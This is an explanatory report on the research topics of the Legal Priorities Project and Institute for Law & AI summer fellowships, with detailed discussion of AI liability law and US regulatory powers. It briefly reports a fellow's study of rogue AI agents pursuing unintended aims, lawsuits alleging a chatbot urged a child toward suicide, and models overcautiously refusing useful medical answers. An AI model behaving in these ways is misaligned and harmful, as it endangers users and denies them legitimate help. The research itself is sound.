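# Research topics in the summer fellowships of the Legal Priorities Project and the Institute for Law and AI, 2020 to 2027

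## What is the fellowship, and how have its research topics been chosen?

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is an independent think tank that studies the legal problems artificial intelligence raises. In most summers since 2020 it has paid a group of law students, lawyers and academics to spend two or three months on a research question, guided by its staff. The organisation was called the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) when the programme started. Applications for the summer of 2027 close on 29 January.

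Before each summer the organisation publishes a call for applications. Since 2023 the calls have either listed example research topics or referred applicants to a document that lists them. These lists show what one group of lawyers, with close ties to AI policymakers in Washington and Brussels, thought worth a summer's work. LPP described its 2023 list as non-exhaustive, and every year since, LawAI has invited applicants to suggest other topics.

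### From the Legal Priorities Project to LawAI

*Practical legal analysis for AI policy* traces LawAI's roots to Harvard Law School in 2019, where Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met and set up the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. According to LPP's launch announcement of August 2020, the idea began in the law school's effective altruism group in the autumn of 2018. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. By the time of the announcement, LPP had raised two rounds of funding, registered as a nonprofit and held its first summer fellowship.

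AI was then one interest among several. The founders wanted to start a field of "legal priorities research", in which legal scholars would first determine which problems they ought to work on and then do the legal work on those problems. They drew on longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future should be a leading moral priority, to choose four areas: advanced AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change, and the design of institutions. LPP's research agenda, *Legal Priorities Research* (Winter, Schuett and colleagues, January 2021), kept AI, synthetic biology and institutional design as focus areas, added "meta-research", and marked space governance and animal law for later exploration.

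The fellowship's topics narrowed to AI in 2023. The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) explained the planned shift in its *Annual Report 2022*. It expected transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, to arrive much sooner than it had previously thought. Researchers had begun to agree on which interventions would help, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made legal academics and policymakers more willing to take AI seriously. Longtermism, meanwhile, had become harder to promote to both groups since the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had financed longtermist projects. LPP also thought that an American laboratory would probably build transformative AI first if it came soon, so it planned to put more effort into US law.

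The organisation changed its name within the year. In its 2024 call, it introduced itself as LawAI, "formerly the Legal Priorities Project". The *Institute for Law and AI* page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, dates that call to 7 February 2024. The organisation now works only on AI and had 28 staff at the end of 2025.

### What fellows do, and how many people apply

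Each fellow draws up a research plan with a mentor. Some fellows spend the summer on one long piece, such as a law review article or a policy report, while others do legal research for several staff projects at once. All fellows attend team meetings, occasionally present their work, and comment on other people's drafts. In its 2025 call for applications to the US programme, LawAI added that fellows might help advise policymakers and companies.

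Much of this work never appears in public, so a list of fellows' publications is a poor guide to what they have studied. When a reader of the 2024 call asked whether LawAI would release a compendium of outputs, the organisation replied that fellows might produce publishable research, internal write-ups and private pieces for particular recipients.

Since 2025 the fellowship has had three tracks, which match LawAI's research teams. The US law and policy track and the EU law track cover existing law and current policy debates. Fellows in the third track, Legal Frontiers, develop legal ideas for AI systems more capable than today's. On its current fellowship page, LawAI asks applicants to the first two tracks to have some formal legal training. Legal Frontiers is open to people from fields such as economics, computer science and history who can explain how their research would help lawmakers.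 No track requires previous research on AI.

The fellowship's pay has increased, and part of it now depends on location. In 2023 and 2024, fellows received $10,000 for eight to twelve weeks of remote work. For 2027, the US track pays $2,000 a week for ten weeks, plus $10,000 for fellows who move to Washington for the summer.

Competition for places was strong from the start and has increased. In 2020, LPP took six of 72 applicants, and in 2021 it took fifteen of 148. The 2023 fellowship drew 864 applications, 122 of them from the United States, even though LPP announced it late, with a deadline of 6 July. A commenter on the announcement objected that students at good law schools would have made their summer plans long before then. LPP agreed, and explained that its funder had promised money only if there were suitable applicants, so a late call risked little beyond staff time. Open Philanthropy,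 a large grantmaker, recommended $75,000 for LPP's fellowship in law and AI, enough for seven stipends at the 2023 rate.

LawAI reports 638 applications for 2024 and 4,971 for the summer programme of 2025. Its *Annual Report 2025* gives two rates of growth between those years. The larger, 9.5 times, compares 638 applications in 2024 with 6,089 applications to the "Seasonal Research Fellowship" in 2025. The seasonal figure covers more than the summer, since applications for LawAI's *Winter Research Fellowship (US Law & Policy)*, part of the first winter programme, closed on 12 October 2025. The smaller rate, 6.8 times, is for the summer fellowship alone, but it doesn't match the 638 applications reported for 2024. It implies about 731 applications that year, whereas growth from 638 to 4,971 would be 7.8 times.

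Neither rounding nor the winter programme can explain that gap. The winter programme did not exist in 2024, so the summer and seasonal totals for that year should be the same. LawAI must have counted 2024 in two different ways or made a mistake, and the report has no explanation. The number of applications may also exceed the number of applicants, because LawAI's current rules require a separate form for each track. The figures show only that applications grew roughly sevenfold or eightfold in one year.

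### Who chooses the topic

In the fellowship's first two years, applicants chose their own research topics. The Legal Priorities Project wrote in *Highlights from LPP's field-building efforts* (2023) that it encouraged them to suggest a topic when they applied, and that most then worked on that project through the summer. One 2021 fellow later remarked on how much freedom the group had. The topics ranged widely. One of Colin Bradley's fellowship projects, for example, became a *Stanford Law Review* article arguing that the Constitution's Petition Clause requires electoral districts to be drawn by total population, a subject not closely related to global catastrophe.

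In March 2023, LPP announced that future fellows would instead choose from a list of topics that it and partner organisations had compiled, so that relevant decision-makers would be more likely to use the research. In its annual report, LPP mentioned "bespoke topics" and a smaller group of five to ten fellows, whom staff could supervise more closely. The reasoning is sensible, since law students seldom know which questions legislative drafters will face a few months later. Still, some projects under the old system proved useful to LPP, which credits one 2021 project with informing its later work on litigation and another with supplying a new chapter of its research agenda.

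The strict version of the new system lasted only one summer. The Legal Priorities Project's *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023* (2023) listed nine possible topics, from which fellows were to select one and then refine the question in their first days. Applicants still had some say, since they could indicate on the form which topics they would particularly like, and LPP was willing in exceptional cases to consider proposals on existential risk outside AI.

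Eight of the nine were legal research topics, and the ninth was to develop a syllabus for a course on law and transformative AI. The syllabus was probably included because of a hiring problem described in LPP's annual report. The organisation had struggled to hire senior legal researchers who already knew the subject, and most of its otherwise well-qualified applicants were new to it. A ready-made course could help law schools train people in the subject. The syllabus was no longer on the list a year later.

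*Announcing the Institute for Law & AI's 2024 Summer Research Fellowship* also listed nine items, this time as headings with questions under them. But fellows would now choose a question with a supervisor, and LawAI was open to other suggestions if they concerned the risks of transformative AI.

In 2025, LawAI stopped listing detailed questions in its calls. It now refers applicants to its workstreams, the standing research programmes of its teams, and leaves the fellow and mentor to settle the topic. In the 2025 calls, LawAI listed four workstreams for the US track, by title only, and two for the Legal Frontiers track. In the 2026 call for EU law and the 2027 call for the US track, it named none and told applicants to read a separate workstream document before applying.

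The EU team has since gained more say in the choice of topics. Under its 2027 call, a fellow can join an existing project or develop a new one with a mentor. The team's priorities and the fellow's expertise both shape the choice, and those priorities may change with events. LawAI has also dropped "Research" from the name of the US track, now called the Summer Fellowship, and the US call mostly uses the word "projects". Fellows may still write law review articles.

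The table compares the years. The purpose for 2020 and 2021 comes from LPP's general descriptions of its work, and the purpose for later years comes from the calls.

| Year | Who settles the topic | Headings in the call | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Applicant proposes it | None recorded | Research on "the world's most pressing problems" |
| 2021 | Applicant proposes it | None recorded | "Longtermist legal research" |
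| 2022 | No summer fellowship | – | – |
| 2023 | Fellow, from LPP's list | Tort liability; product liability; litigation; major questions doctrine; First Amendment; new international organisation; powers of US agencies; influence of different jurisdictions; course syllabus | Mitigating "existential risks" from AI |
| 2024 | Fellow and supervisor | Liability; existing authority; First Amendment; international institutions; comparative law; EU law; anticipatory regulation; adaptive regulation; other specific proposals | Addressing risks from transformative AI |
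| 2025 | Fellow and mentor | US: institutions and procedures; law and compute; international regulatory institutions; liability and insurance. Legal Frontiers: AI agents and the rule of law; international regulatory institutions | AI that is "beneficial and safe for the public" |
| 2026 | Fellow and mentor | EU law: see workstream document. Legal Frontiers: AI agents; the rule of law; international regulatory institutions | AI that is "beneficial and safe for the public" |
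| 2027 | Fellow and mentor; on the EU track, team priorities too | US: see workstream document. EU law: most capable AI models; enforcement of the AI Act; Germany. Legal Frontiers: law-following AI; automated governance and the rule of law | AI that promotes "safety, security, and the rule of law" |

LPP seems not to have run a summer fellowship in 2022. Its history of its programmes lists fellowships for 2020 and 2021 but none for 2022. Its annual report for 2022 describes a one-week Summer Institute in Oxford for 35 people, a writing competition, a conference and a workshop, but no summer fellowship. One Summer Institute participant did report having started "a fellowship at LPP" within four months, so LPP may have taken on individuals outside any summer group.

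The 2026 row is based on LawAI's *2026 Summer Research Fellowship*, a notice for all three tracks, and on the call for EU law. The Legal Frontiers headings may not match LawAI's wording, because they come from *Research Fellow, Legal Frontiers (Summer 2026)*, a machine-written summary on an effective altruism opportunities board.

### Catastrophic risk in the calls

Several of the 2021 projects dealt directly with catastrophic risks, from AI and other sources. José Villalobos began the summer by studying the limits of collective decision-making in the face of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He then turned to whether existential risk could be reduced through impact litigation, lawsuits brought to change law or policy well beyond the parties in court, according to LawAI's *José Jaime Villalobos* page. He later joined LPP's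 staff and finished an internal report on the subject in 2022, and the work contributed to an LPP project on litigation against biological risks.

Daniel Bertram studied legal frameworks for extreme climate change, the area that LPP had named at its launch and then left out of the main part of its 2021 agenda. His work was to return to the agenda as a chapter of its own. Marta Kartawik's project was about AI, but about its economic regulation: what competition agencies should do, and whether regulation needs a theory that reaches above the level of the state. Another fellow, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, looked for ways to represent future generations in American democracy. (LPP places his fellowship in 2020 in one document and 2021 in another.)

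By 2023 the fellowship's subject had narrowed to AI, and LPP described the risks in starker terms. It invited people to work on "how the law can help to mitigate existential risks from artificial intelligence". It wanted candidates who were willing to engage with those risks, and it asked applicants how well they knew the debate about them and what drew them to it. A year later LawAI sought people who wanted to address "risks from transformative artificial intelligence", and its announcement no longer used the word "existential".

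Under the 2025 call for the US track, projects should fit a mission to make major advances in AI "beneficial and safe for the public". The call does not use the word "risk". The wording of the mission changed again in the 2027 calls, to advances that promote "safety, security, and the rule of law".

The last of these changes is smaller than it appears. All three 2027 calls still contain the older aim that AI should be "beneficial and safe for society", and the 2025 calls already described LawAI as promoting "security, welfare, and the rule of law". For 2027, LawAI moved that phrase into the sentence about what fellows' projects must serve, replacing "welfare" with "safety".

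The topics give reason to doubt that the fellowship has retreated from catastrophic risk, even though the word "existential" disappeared from them between 2023 and 2024. Five of the nine headings of 2024 continue items from the year before: liability, the powers of US agencies, the First Amendment, international institutions and the comparison of jurisdictions. One new topic was how a government might make companies keep the ability to shut their models down, which also suggests that the concern continued.

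The 2025 fellowship also included such work, despite the milder wording. Henry Thompson, an economist on the Legal Frontiers track, studied rogue AI agents, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. He used a simple model to argue that ordinary constraints, such as budgets and government sanctions, can lead such agents to behave normally. LawAI featured him in its annual report, so he may not be typical, but the organisation was clearly willing to publicise work on the subject.

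LawAI gives no reason for the rewording in its calls. In its annual report, LPP wrote that lawyers and officials had grown wary of longtermism, and that it had been adjusting its arguments and tone to avoid polarising the people it spoke to. This is a likely reason for describing the same research in plainer terms.

Who can apply comfortably and what they can propose did change. The 2023 application form raised existential risk with every candidate. The first interview for 2027 covers the candidate's view of AI development and its implications for society, law and policy, which someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched can discuss honestly. In the 2027 call for Legal Frontiers, LawAI names automated governance as one of the team's two main subjects, so a fellow could spend a summer on how officials should use AI without taking any view on whether it might end civilisation. Topics outside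 AI had already been restricted in 2023, when the calls still expressed the most alarm. Once the fellowship was about AI, a project like Bertram's on extreme climate change could get in only as an exception.

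## What did the calls ask about liability, litigation and insurance?

Every call that has listed topics in US law has included liability. In 2023, three of the nine topics listed by the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) were tort liability, product liability and the role of litigation in reducing risks from transformative AI. Within tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever harmed them, LPP singled out "strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities", which applies even to careful defendants. José Villalobos had already worked on litigation as a fellow in 2021.

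A year later LawAI merged these into one broader question about how existing liability regimes will apply to harms that AI causes or makes possible. It also asked what is distinctive about AI in such cases, and how courts and legislatures can respond. The last item on the list mentioned insurance for the first time, asking how governments or private industry might develop an effective insurance market.

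The 2025 call for the US track treated liability and insurance as a single workstream. LawAI lists the workstream's questions in that year's annual report: how will liability law and insurance markets work by default, what will they do well, and what gaps will emerge? These questions start from what happens if the law doesn't change, whereas in 2023 LPP had named particular legal tools that might restrain AI developers.

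LawAI studies liability for two reasons. Courts impose it after the harm, so they can fit the remedy to the facts, and the prospect of paying gives companies an incentive to adopt safety procedures beforehand. Much of the research since 2023 has been about whether that incentive is strong enough.

### What an injured person would have to prove

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the machines stop, and a patient dies. The patient's family sues the model's developer.

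Negligence is the default rule. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan writes that it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. A family suing a developer over a death in an attack must show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the death. If the developer skipped a round of safety tests, for example, the family must show that the tests would have led it to withhold the model or add a safeguard that would have stopped the attack. According to a Lawfare article, breaking a safety statute or ignoring industry practice counts as strong evidence of negligence. Negligence law seldom covers purely financial or emotional harm, so a consumer defrauded by an AI sales agent might have no claim.

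Under strict liability, the family need not show fault. The version LPP named applies to activities such as blasting. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. If releasing the model meets both conditions, the family mainly has to prove that the model caused the death.

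For product liability, the family must show that the model is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the death. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item, so the term rarely fits a fault that every copy of a model shares. A design defect claim is more promising. Some courts test for a design defect by weighing the design's risks against its benefits, much as they would in a negligence case, and others ask whether the product was less safe than consumers expect. A missing warning can also make a product defective.

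Product liability covers only products that someone has sold or distributed. Ramakrishnan points out that it would therefore not cover a model stolen from the developer's servers, or one the developer used only internally. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida decided at an early stage that a chatbot is a product, and the parties later settled.

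*Insuring emerging risks* (2024) suggests that courts might also treat AI agents like employees. Designers or users would then be liable for torts committed by agents acting for them, as employers are for torts their staff commit at work.

### Strict liability against negligence

Gabriel Weil has argued at length for strict liability. He teaches at Touro Law Center and is a non-resident senior fellow at LawAI, according to AI Frontiers' *Gabriel Weil* page, so his papers are not summer fellows' work. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to dynamite and pet tigers, whose owners must pay for injuries even if they took reasonable precautions.

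His *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* is among the April 2026 papers on LawAI's *Research* page. As Ramakrishnan summarises it, its central claim is that some failures come from behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent. A court that applies negligence looks for a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. If no such precaution exists, the victim loses, and the developer can ignore the danger when deciding whether to build the model at all.

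Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania judgment, *Lance v. Wyeth*, under which a drug company breaches its duty if it knowingly markets a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to foresee or prevent. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions, and he thinks the other defence would invite punitive damages, extra sums that punish the defendant. His reply is convincing for a chatbot that urges a child to commit suicide, but less so for a developer that followed every known practice and met a wholly new kind of failure, since he accepts that judges sometimes refuse to let juries decide whether an activity was worth its risks.

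Weil also argues that AI models are so opaque that victims will struggle to show that better testing would have prevented their injuries. Ramakrishnan answers that courts relax the requirement to prove causation when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan would go further and let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone.

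*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu 2026) proposes a similar reform. Negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and a developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular chain of events. Abungu replies that models are opaque partly because developers chose accuracy and efficiency over interpretability. Under this proposal, courts would use broad categories that favour victims to decide whether a duty exists, and would keep the detailed inquiry for breach and causation. Such reforms move negligence some way towards strict liability, as Ramakrishnan concedes about his own.

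His best argument against strict liability is that it can discourage useful answers. For example, if a developer must pay whenever someone uses its model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine for self-harm, but earns little from the many people the answer helps, it will make the model refuse too often. Weil proposes that governments subsidise useful kinds of AI. But a general subsidy leaves the developer with the same reason to suppress that particular answer, and a subsidy precise enough to change that decision would be very hard to run. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect if the cost of insuring them against injury rises by more than the extra safety is worth.

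A narrower rule would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. This answers much of the objection about benefits, but it may not fit existing law. Courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, such as gun dealers. Weil argues that training frontier models is clearly not in common usage, because it takes so much computing power, and that the dispute will be over whether the risk stays high despite reasonable care. Ramakrishnan expects the argument about common usage to weaken as more developers build such models. A legislature could settle the matter by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous.

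Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that the liability rule should vary with the kind of AI and the kind of harm. That seems right given the arguments above, because the objection about benefits is strongest for everyday advice, where users lose a great deal from refusals, while Weil's point about unpredictable failures is strongest for rare disasters.

### When the harm is larger than the company

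No choice of liability rule fully solves the problem of rare disasters, because a developer can lose no more than it owns. For example, a hypothetical developer with $1 billion in assets might have a new model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm would be $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment would be only 1% of its assets, or $10 million. A precaution that cost $20 million and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm to the public by $500 million but save the developer only $5 million, so a developer that considered only its own losses would not buy it.

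Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Weil uses a broader term, "practically non-compensable", for harms after which nobody can sue or collect. He counts human extinction among them in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay for the risk before any harm occurred. An insurer that covered the whole $100 billion would have to charge at least $1 billion. Halving the risk would cut the premium by about $500 million, so the developer would be willing to pay $20 million for the precaution. But a $1 billion premium would put it out of business, so it would have to reduce the risk first, raise more money or drop the project.

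It is difficult to find an insurer that offers enough cover. If the largest policy on offer covered $10 billion, the expected payment would rise only to $100 million, a tenth of the expected harm. Insurers also need to tell safe developers from reckless ones. *Overcoming Judgment-Proofness*, a paper by Weil that LawAI lists for February 2026, discusses insurance as a remedy, and *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a memo that cites a draft of it, describes what can go wrong. If two laboratories pay the same premium but only one tests its models rigorously, the safer one subsidises the other. A single faulty update could affect thousands of customers and produce many claims at once. Insured companies may also take less care, although deductibles, inspections and premiums based on a company's record can counteract this.

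Insurers have sometimes made an industry safer and sometimes failed to, as Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Building codes are an encouraging example. CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that American towns almost always adopt the model codes because insurers grade how strictly each town enforces them. Insurers can have the same influence over AI only if they want the business, and CSIS's title indicates that it thinks they are retreating.

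Several proposals try to find the missing money:

- Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would have the government cover developers in return for compulsory fees, and would set the fees by surveying experts about the risk.
- A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier companies jointly pay whatever one of them could not, which would give them a reason to watch each other.
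- Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, favour catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs.

With punitive damages for near misses, a court would charge the developer extra after a small accident that could have become a disaster. Suppose the invented model also has a 10% chance of causing such an accident. To make up the missing $990 million in expected payments, the court would have to award $9.9 billion each time. But the developer has only $1 billion, so its expected payment for near misses could not exceed $100 million. Some disasters may also happen without a smaller accident first, and current law reserves punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to others.

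The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* sets out Weil's proposal to combine strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for the risks that insurance can't cover. The arithmetic supports this combination. If a $10 billion policy also paid punitive damages, the disaster itself would account for $100 million in expected payments, and awards of $9 billion per near miss would account for the other $900 million. The scheme still depends on courts recognising near misses and putting a rough figure on disasters that have never happened.

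Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence works better than strict liability when a developer could become insolvent. Under strict liability, a big enough disaster bankrupts a developer whether or not it was careful. Under negligence, taking care also gives the developer a chance of owing nothing. He imagines a developer worth $5 billion, a possible harm of $200 billion, and three safety programmes. The basic one costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%.

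He says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes, but his figures support this only for the advanced one. Under strict liability, the basic programme is the cheapest choice, at $60 million including the 1% risk of losing everything, against $75 million for the advanced one. Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer pays only its $50 million price, which makes it the cheapest choice. The comprehensive programme never pays for itself, because a developer with no programme expects to lose $100 million, half of what the comprehensive one costs. Yet moving from the advanced programme to the comprehensive one would prevent $800 million in expected harm for an extra $150 million.

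At least one summer fellow has studied incentives of this kind. According to LawAI's *Thomas Dorsey* page, Dorsey's research on the US track concerns "partial liability and incentive alignment for A.I. firms". The fellowship must date from 2025 or 2026, because the separate US track began in 2025 and the 2027 fellows have not started. LawAI doesn't define partial liability, which usually means that a defendant pays for a share of the harm.

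### What courts and legislatures have done

The first large group of lawsuits concerns chatbots and suicide or violence, which are very different from the disasters LPP had in mind in 2023. But these suits do show that litigation can expose how a company handled safety. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a teenage boy alleges that the company cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Suits over defective cars have helped start recalls by revealing such evidence, and Ramakrishnan expects negligence claims to reveal more than strict liability claims would, because the plaintiff has to investigate the company's conduct.

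California has passed a law that stops defendants from pleading that an AI acted autonomously. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, included the same rule in two model bills for state legislatures to adopt.

The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, so victims would not have to argue over the two-part test. According to the organization's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the bill applies when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and only their developers pay damages. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, stays liable for foreseeable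 catastrophes for five years.

These limits address the worry about medical advice and other everyday uses. They also confine strict liability to the harms a developer is least likely to be able to pay for. A very large company could pay a $1 billion claim, so the bill would give it good reason to prevent disasters of that size. For much larger disasters, the bill makes every frontier developer behind the model liable for the whole loss, but the institute does not list compulsory insurance among the bill's provisions.

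The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would define frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The victim would still have to prove a defect. Courts would consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model, how well the developer protected it from theft and misuse, and how rigorously the developer tested it before release. Developers would have to keep their test results and logs for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. These record-keeping rules help with the problem of proof more directly than any change in the standard of care. Ramakrishnan complains that product liability draws juries' attention to the finished product and away from the company's procedures, but the bill would have courts consider several of those procedures.

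Weil and Ramakrishnan both see limits to liability. In *The Limits of Liability*, Weil (2024) writes that it is a weak tool against governments, which often have immunity and whose officials respond more to politics than to money. Liability would lose much of its force if a state nationalised the leading laboratories. He thinks government AI will probably need other constraints, such as systems that refuse to break the law.

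Ramakrishnan's doubts extend to private companies. Fear of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for dangers or disclosing them, because a record of known risks helps plaintiffs in court. It can even give developers a reason to publish a model's weights rather than keep the model on their own servers, where logs might show that an attacker had used it. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, and that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that they are emerging. Weil still calls liability the "indispensable core" of AI governance, while Ramakrishnan wants the law to make developers investigate and reduce their risks before anyone is hurt, with independent experts or officials checking the work.

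## What did the calls ask about governments' power to regulate frontier AI?

Liability mostly applies after someone has been hurt, but the calls also asked whether a government could require developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to take precautions beforehand. In 2023 the Legal Priorities Project listed three topics on American regulation: which powers federal agencies already have, whether the "major questions doctrine" would limit them, and how the First Amendment affects AI rules. LawAI kept all three in 2024 but included the doctrine in its question about existing powers.

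A single order can raise all of these questions. Suppose a federal agency tells every frontier developer to test whether its models help people make biological weapons, and to publish the results. The agency needs a statute that permits this. A court may doubt that Congress meant the statute to reach so far, and a developer may object that the government can't force it to speak.

### What an agency can do with old statutes

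LawAI's memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys federal powers that might let the government track and license AI chips, the training of frontier models and their release. It concludes that these powers are not enough to create such a tracking and licensing system. The memo ranks the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, as the most useful. Section 705 of the act lets the president collect information from companies for national defence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI appears to have relied on that section to make developers report safety test results to the Department of Commerce.

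The department had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, and it last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. An article on Lawfare calls this part of the act a "potpourri" of administrative provisions. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that the order stretched the statute beyond its text and history. The memo calls the public arguments against the order legally dubious but acknowledges that an open-ended duty to report was unusual. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

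Section 705 would support only part of the imagined order. An agency could use it to demand test results that a developer already has, but a power to collect information doesn't obviously include a power to order new tests, let alone to make anyone publish the results. The Federal Trade Commission might try using its authority over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It could fairly easily pursue a developer that lied about its tests, but to order tests, it would have to persuade a court that releasing an untested model is "unfair". *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024) points out that the phrase "unfair or deceptive" dates from 1938.

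Until 2024, the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron* would have helped the agency. Under *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Bullock gives the example of a law that let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". The department decided that motors of up to three horsepower were small. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to count. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won.

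In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended this deference by a 6-3 vote in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chevron Decision Will Impact Privacy and AI Regulations*. Judges now choose the reading they think best, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them. The ruling came just as LawAI's 2024 fellows were starting, and it changed the answer to one of their questions. The Federal Trade Commission had needed only a reasonable argument that "unfair" covers untested models, but now it has to convince a judge that this is the best reading of the word.

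Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin (2024), in *After Chevron*, warn against overstating the decision's effect. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. LawAI's paper *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says that a statute expressly telling the Department of Commerce to define such models would probably be safe. The decision weakens agencies most when they rely on a statute older than the technology, which is the situation LPP and LawAI were asking about.

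Courts may reject even the best reading of a statute if the subject is important enough. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had used its duty to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants to justify a plan that would shift how they generated electricity. As Brookings' *The Supreme Court’s major questions doctrine and AI regulation* explains, the Court found the mandate too broad to support the plan and demanded "clear congressional authorization". This requirement, known as the major questions doctrine, applies to matters of great economic or political significance, and judges decide which matters qualify. An order that a few companies report test results might well escape the doctrine, but an order that they withhold any model that fails the tests would be much more vulnerable to it.

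The doctrine therefore leaves the largest decisions to Congress, but Congress may struggle to write a law that lasts. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical statute that lets the Department of Commerce set the "technical conditions" under which a model needs a licence. The department uses a threshold of computing power for ten years, then switches to a test of capability because a new kind of system has become highly capable with little computing power. A court could hold that Congress never clearly approved the switch. Congress could grant wider discretion, but a very broad grant might violate the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on that ground only twice, both in 1935, though some justices want to revive the nondelegation doctrine.

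### The duty to publish

The First Amendment applies to AI transparency laws because publishing is speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use when a law requires a company to disclose information. The most lenient, named after the case *Zauderer*, covers "uncontroversial" facts, and most laws survive it. Under the middle test, *Central Hudson*, a rule on commercial speech must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. The third test, strict scrutiny, applies to most other compelled speech, and laws rarely survive it.

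Much depends on what counts as uncontroversial. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made crisis pregnancy centres disclose facts about their services. It refused to apply the lenient test because the subject was abortion. Lower courts have since rejected cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagree about the danger. Experts disagree at least as much about the dangers of AI.

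Whether the imagined order would survive in court could therefore depend on its wording. An order to publish a model's score on a particular test requires a statement of fact, whereas an order to publish how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe requires a judgement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked a California law of the second kind, which required online services to report on the risks their products pose to children.

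That court now has an AI case, in which Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging California's AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law. In a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he reasoned that the summaries are commercial speech because they help the public choose between models. But he used the middle test instead of the lenient one and warned that xAI might still win. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that the appeal will undo other disclosure laws too. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a ruling was expected before the end of 2026.

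Requiring developers to disclose test results would be easier to defend in one respect than requiring them to disclose training data, because the public interest in preventing mass deaths is stronger. It would be harder to defend if developers also had to interpret the results.

Developers can also object that publication destroys trade secrets. Julius Hattingh, a New Zealand technology lawyer and doctoral student at Yale, was a 2025 LawAI fellow on the Legal Frontiers track (LawAI, *Julius Hattingh*). His *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (September 2025) examined bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois that would make developers publish their safety protocols. All four let developers remove whatever they considered a trade secret, and none set out a process for contesting the removal. A developer with a new testing method that rivals could easily copy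 might lawfully withhold the whole method.

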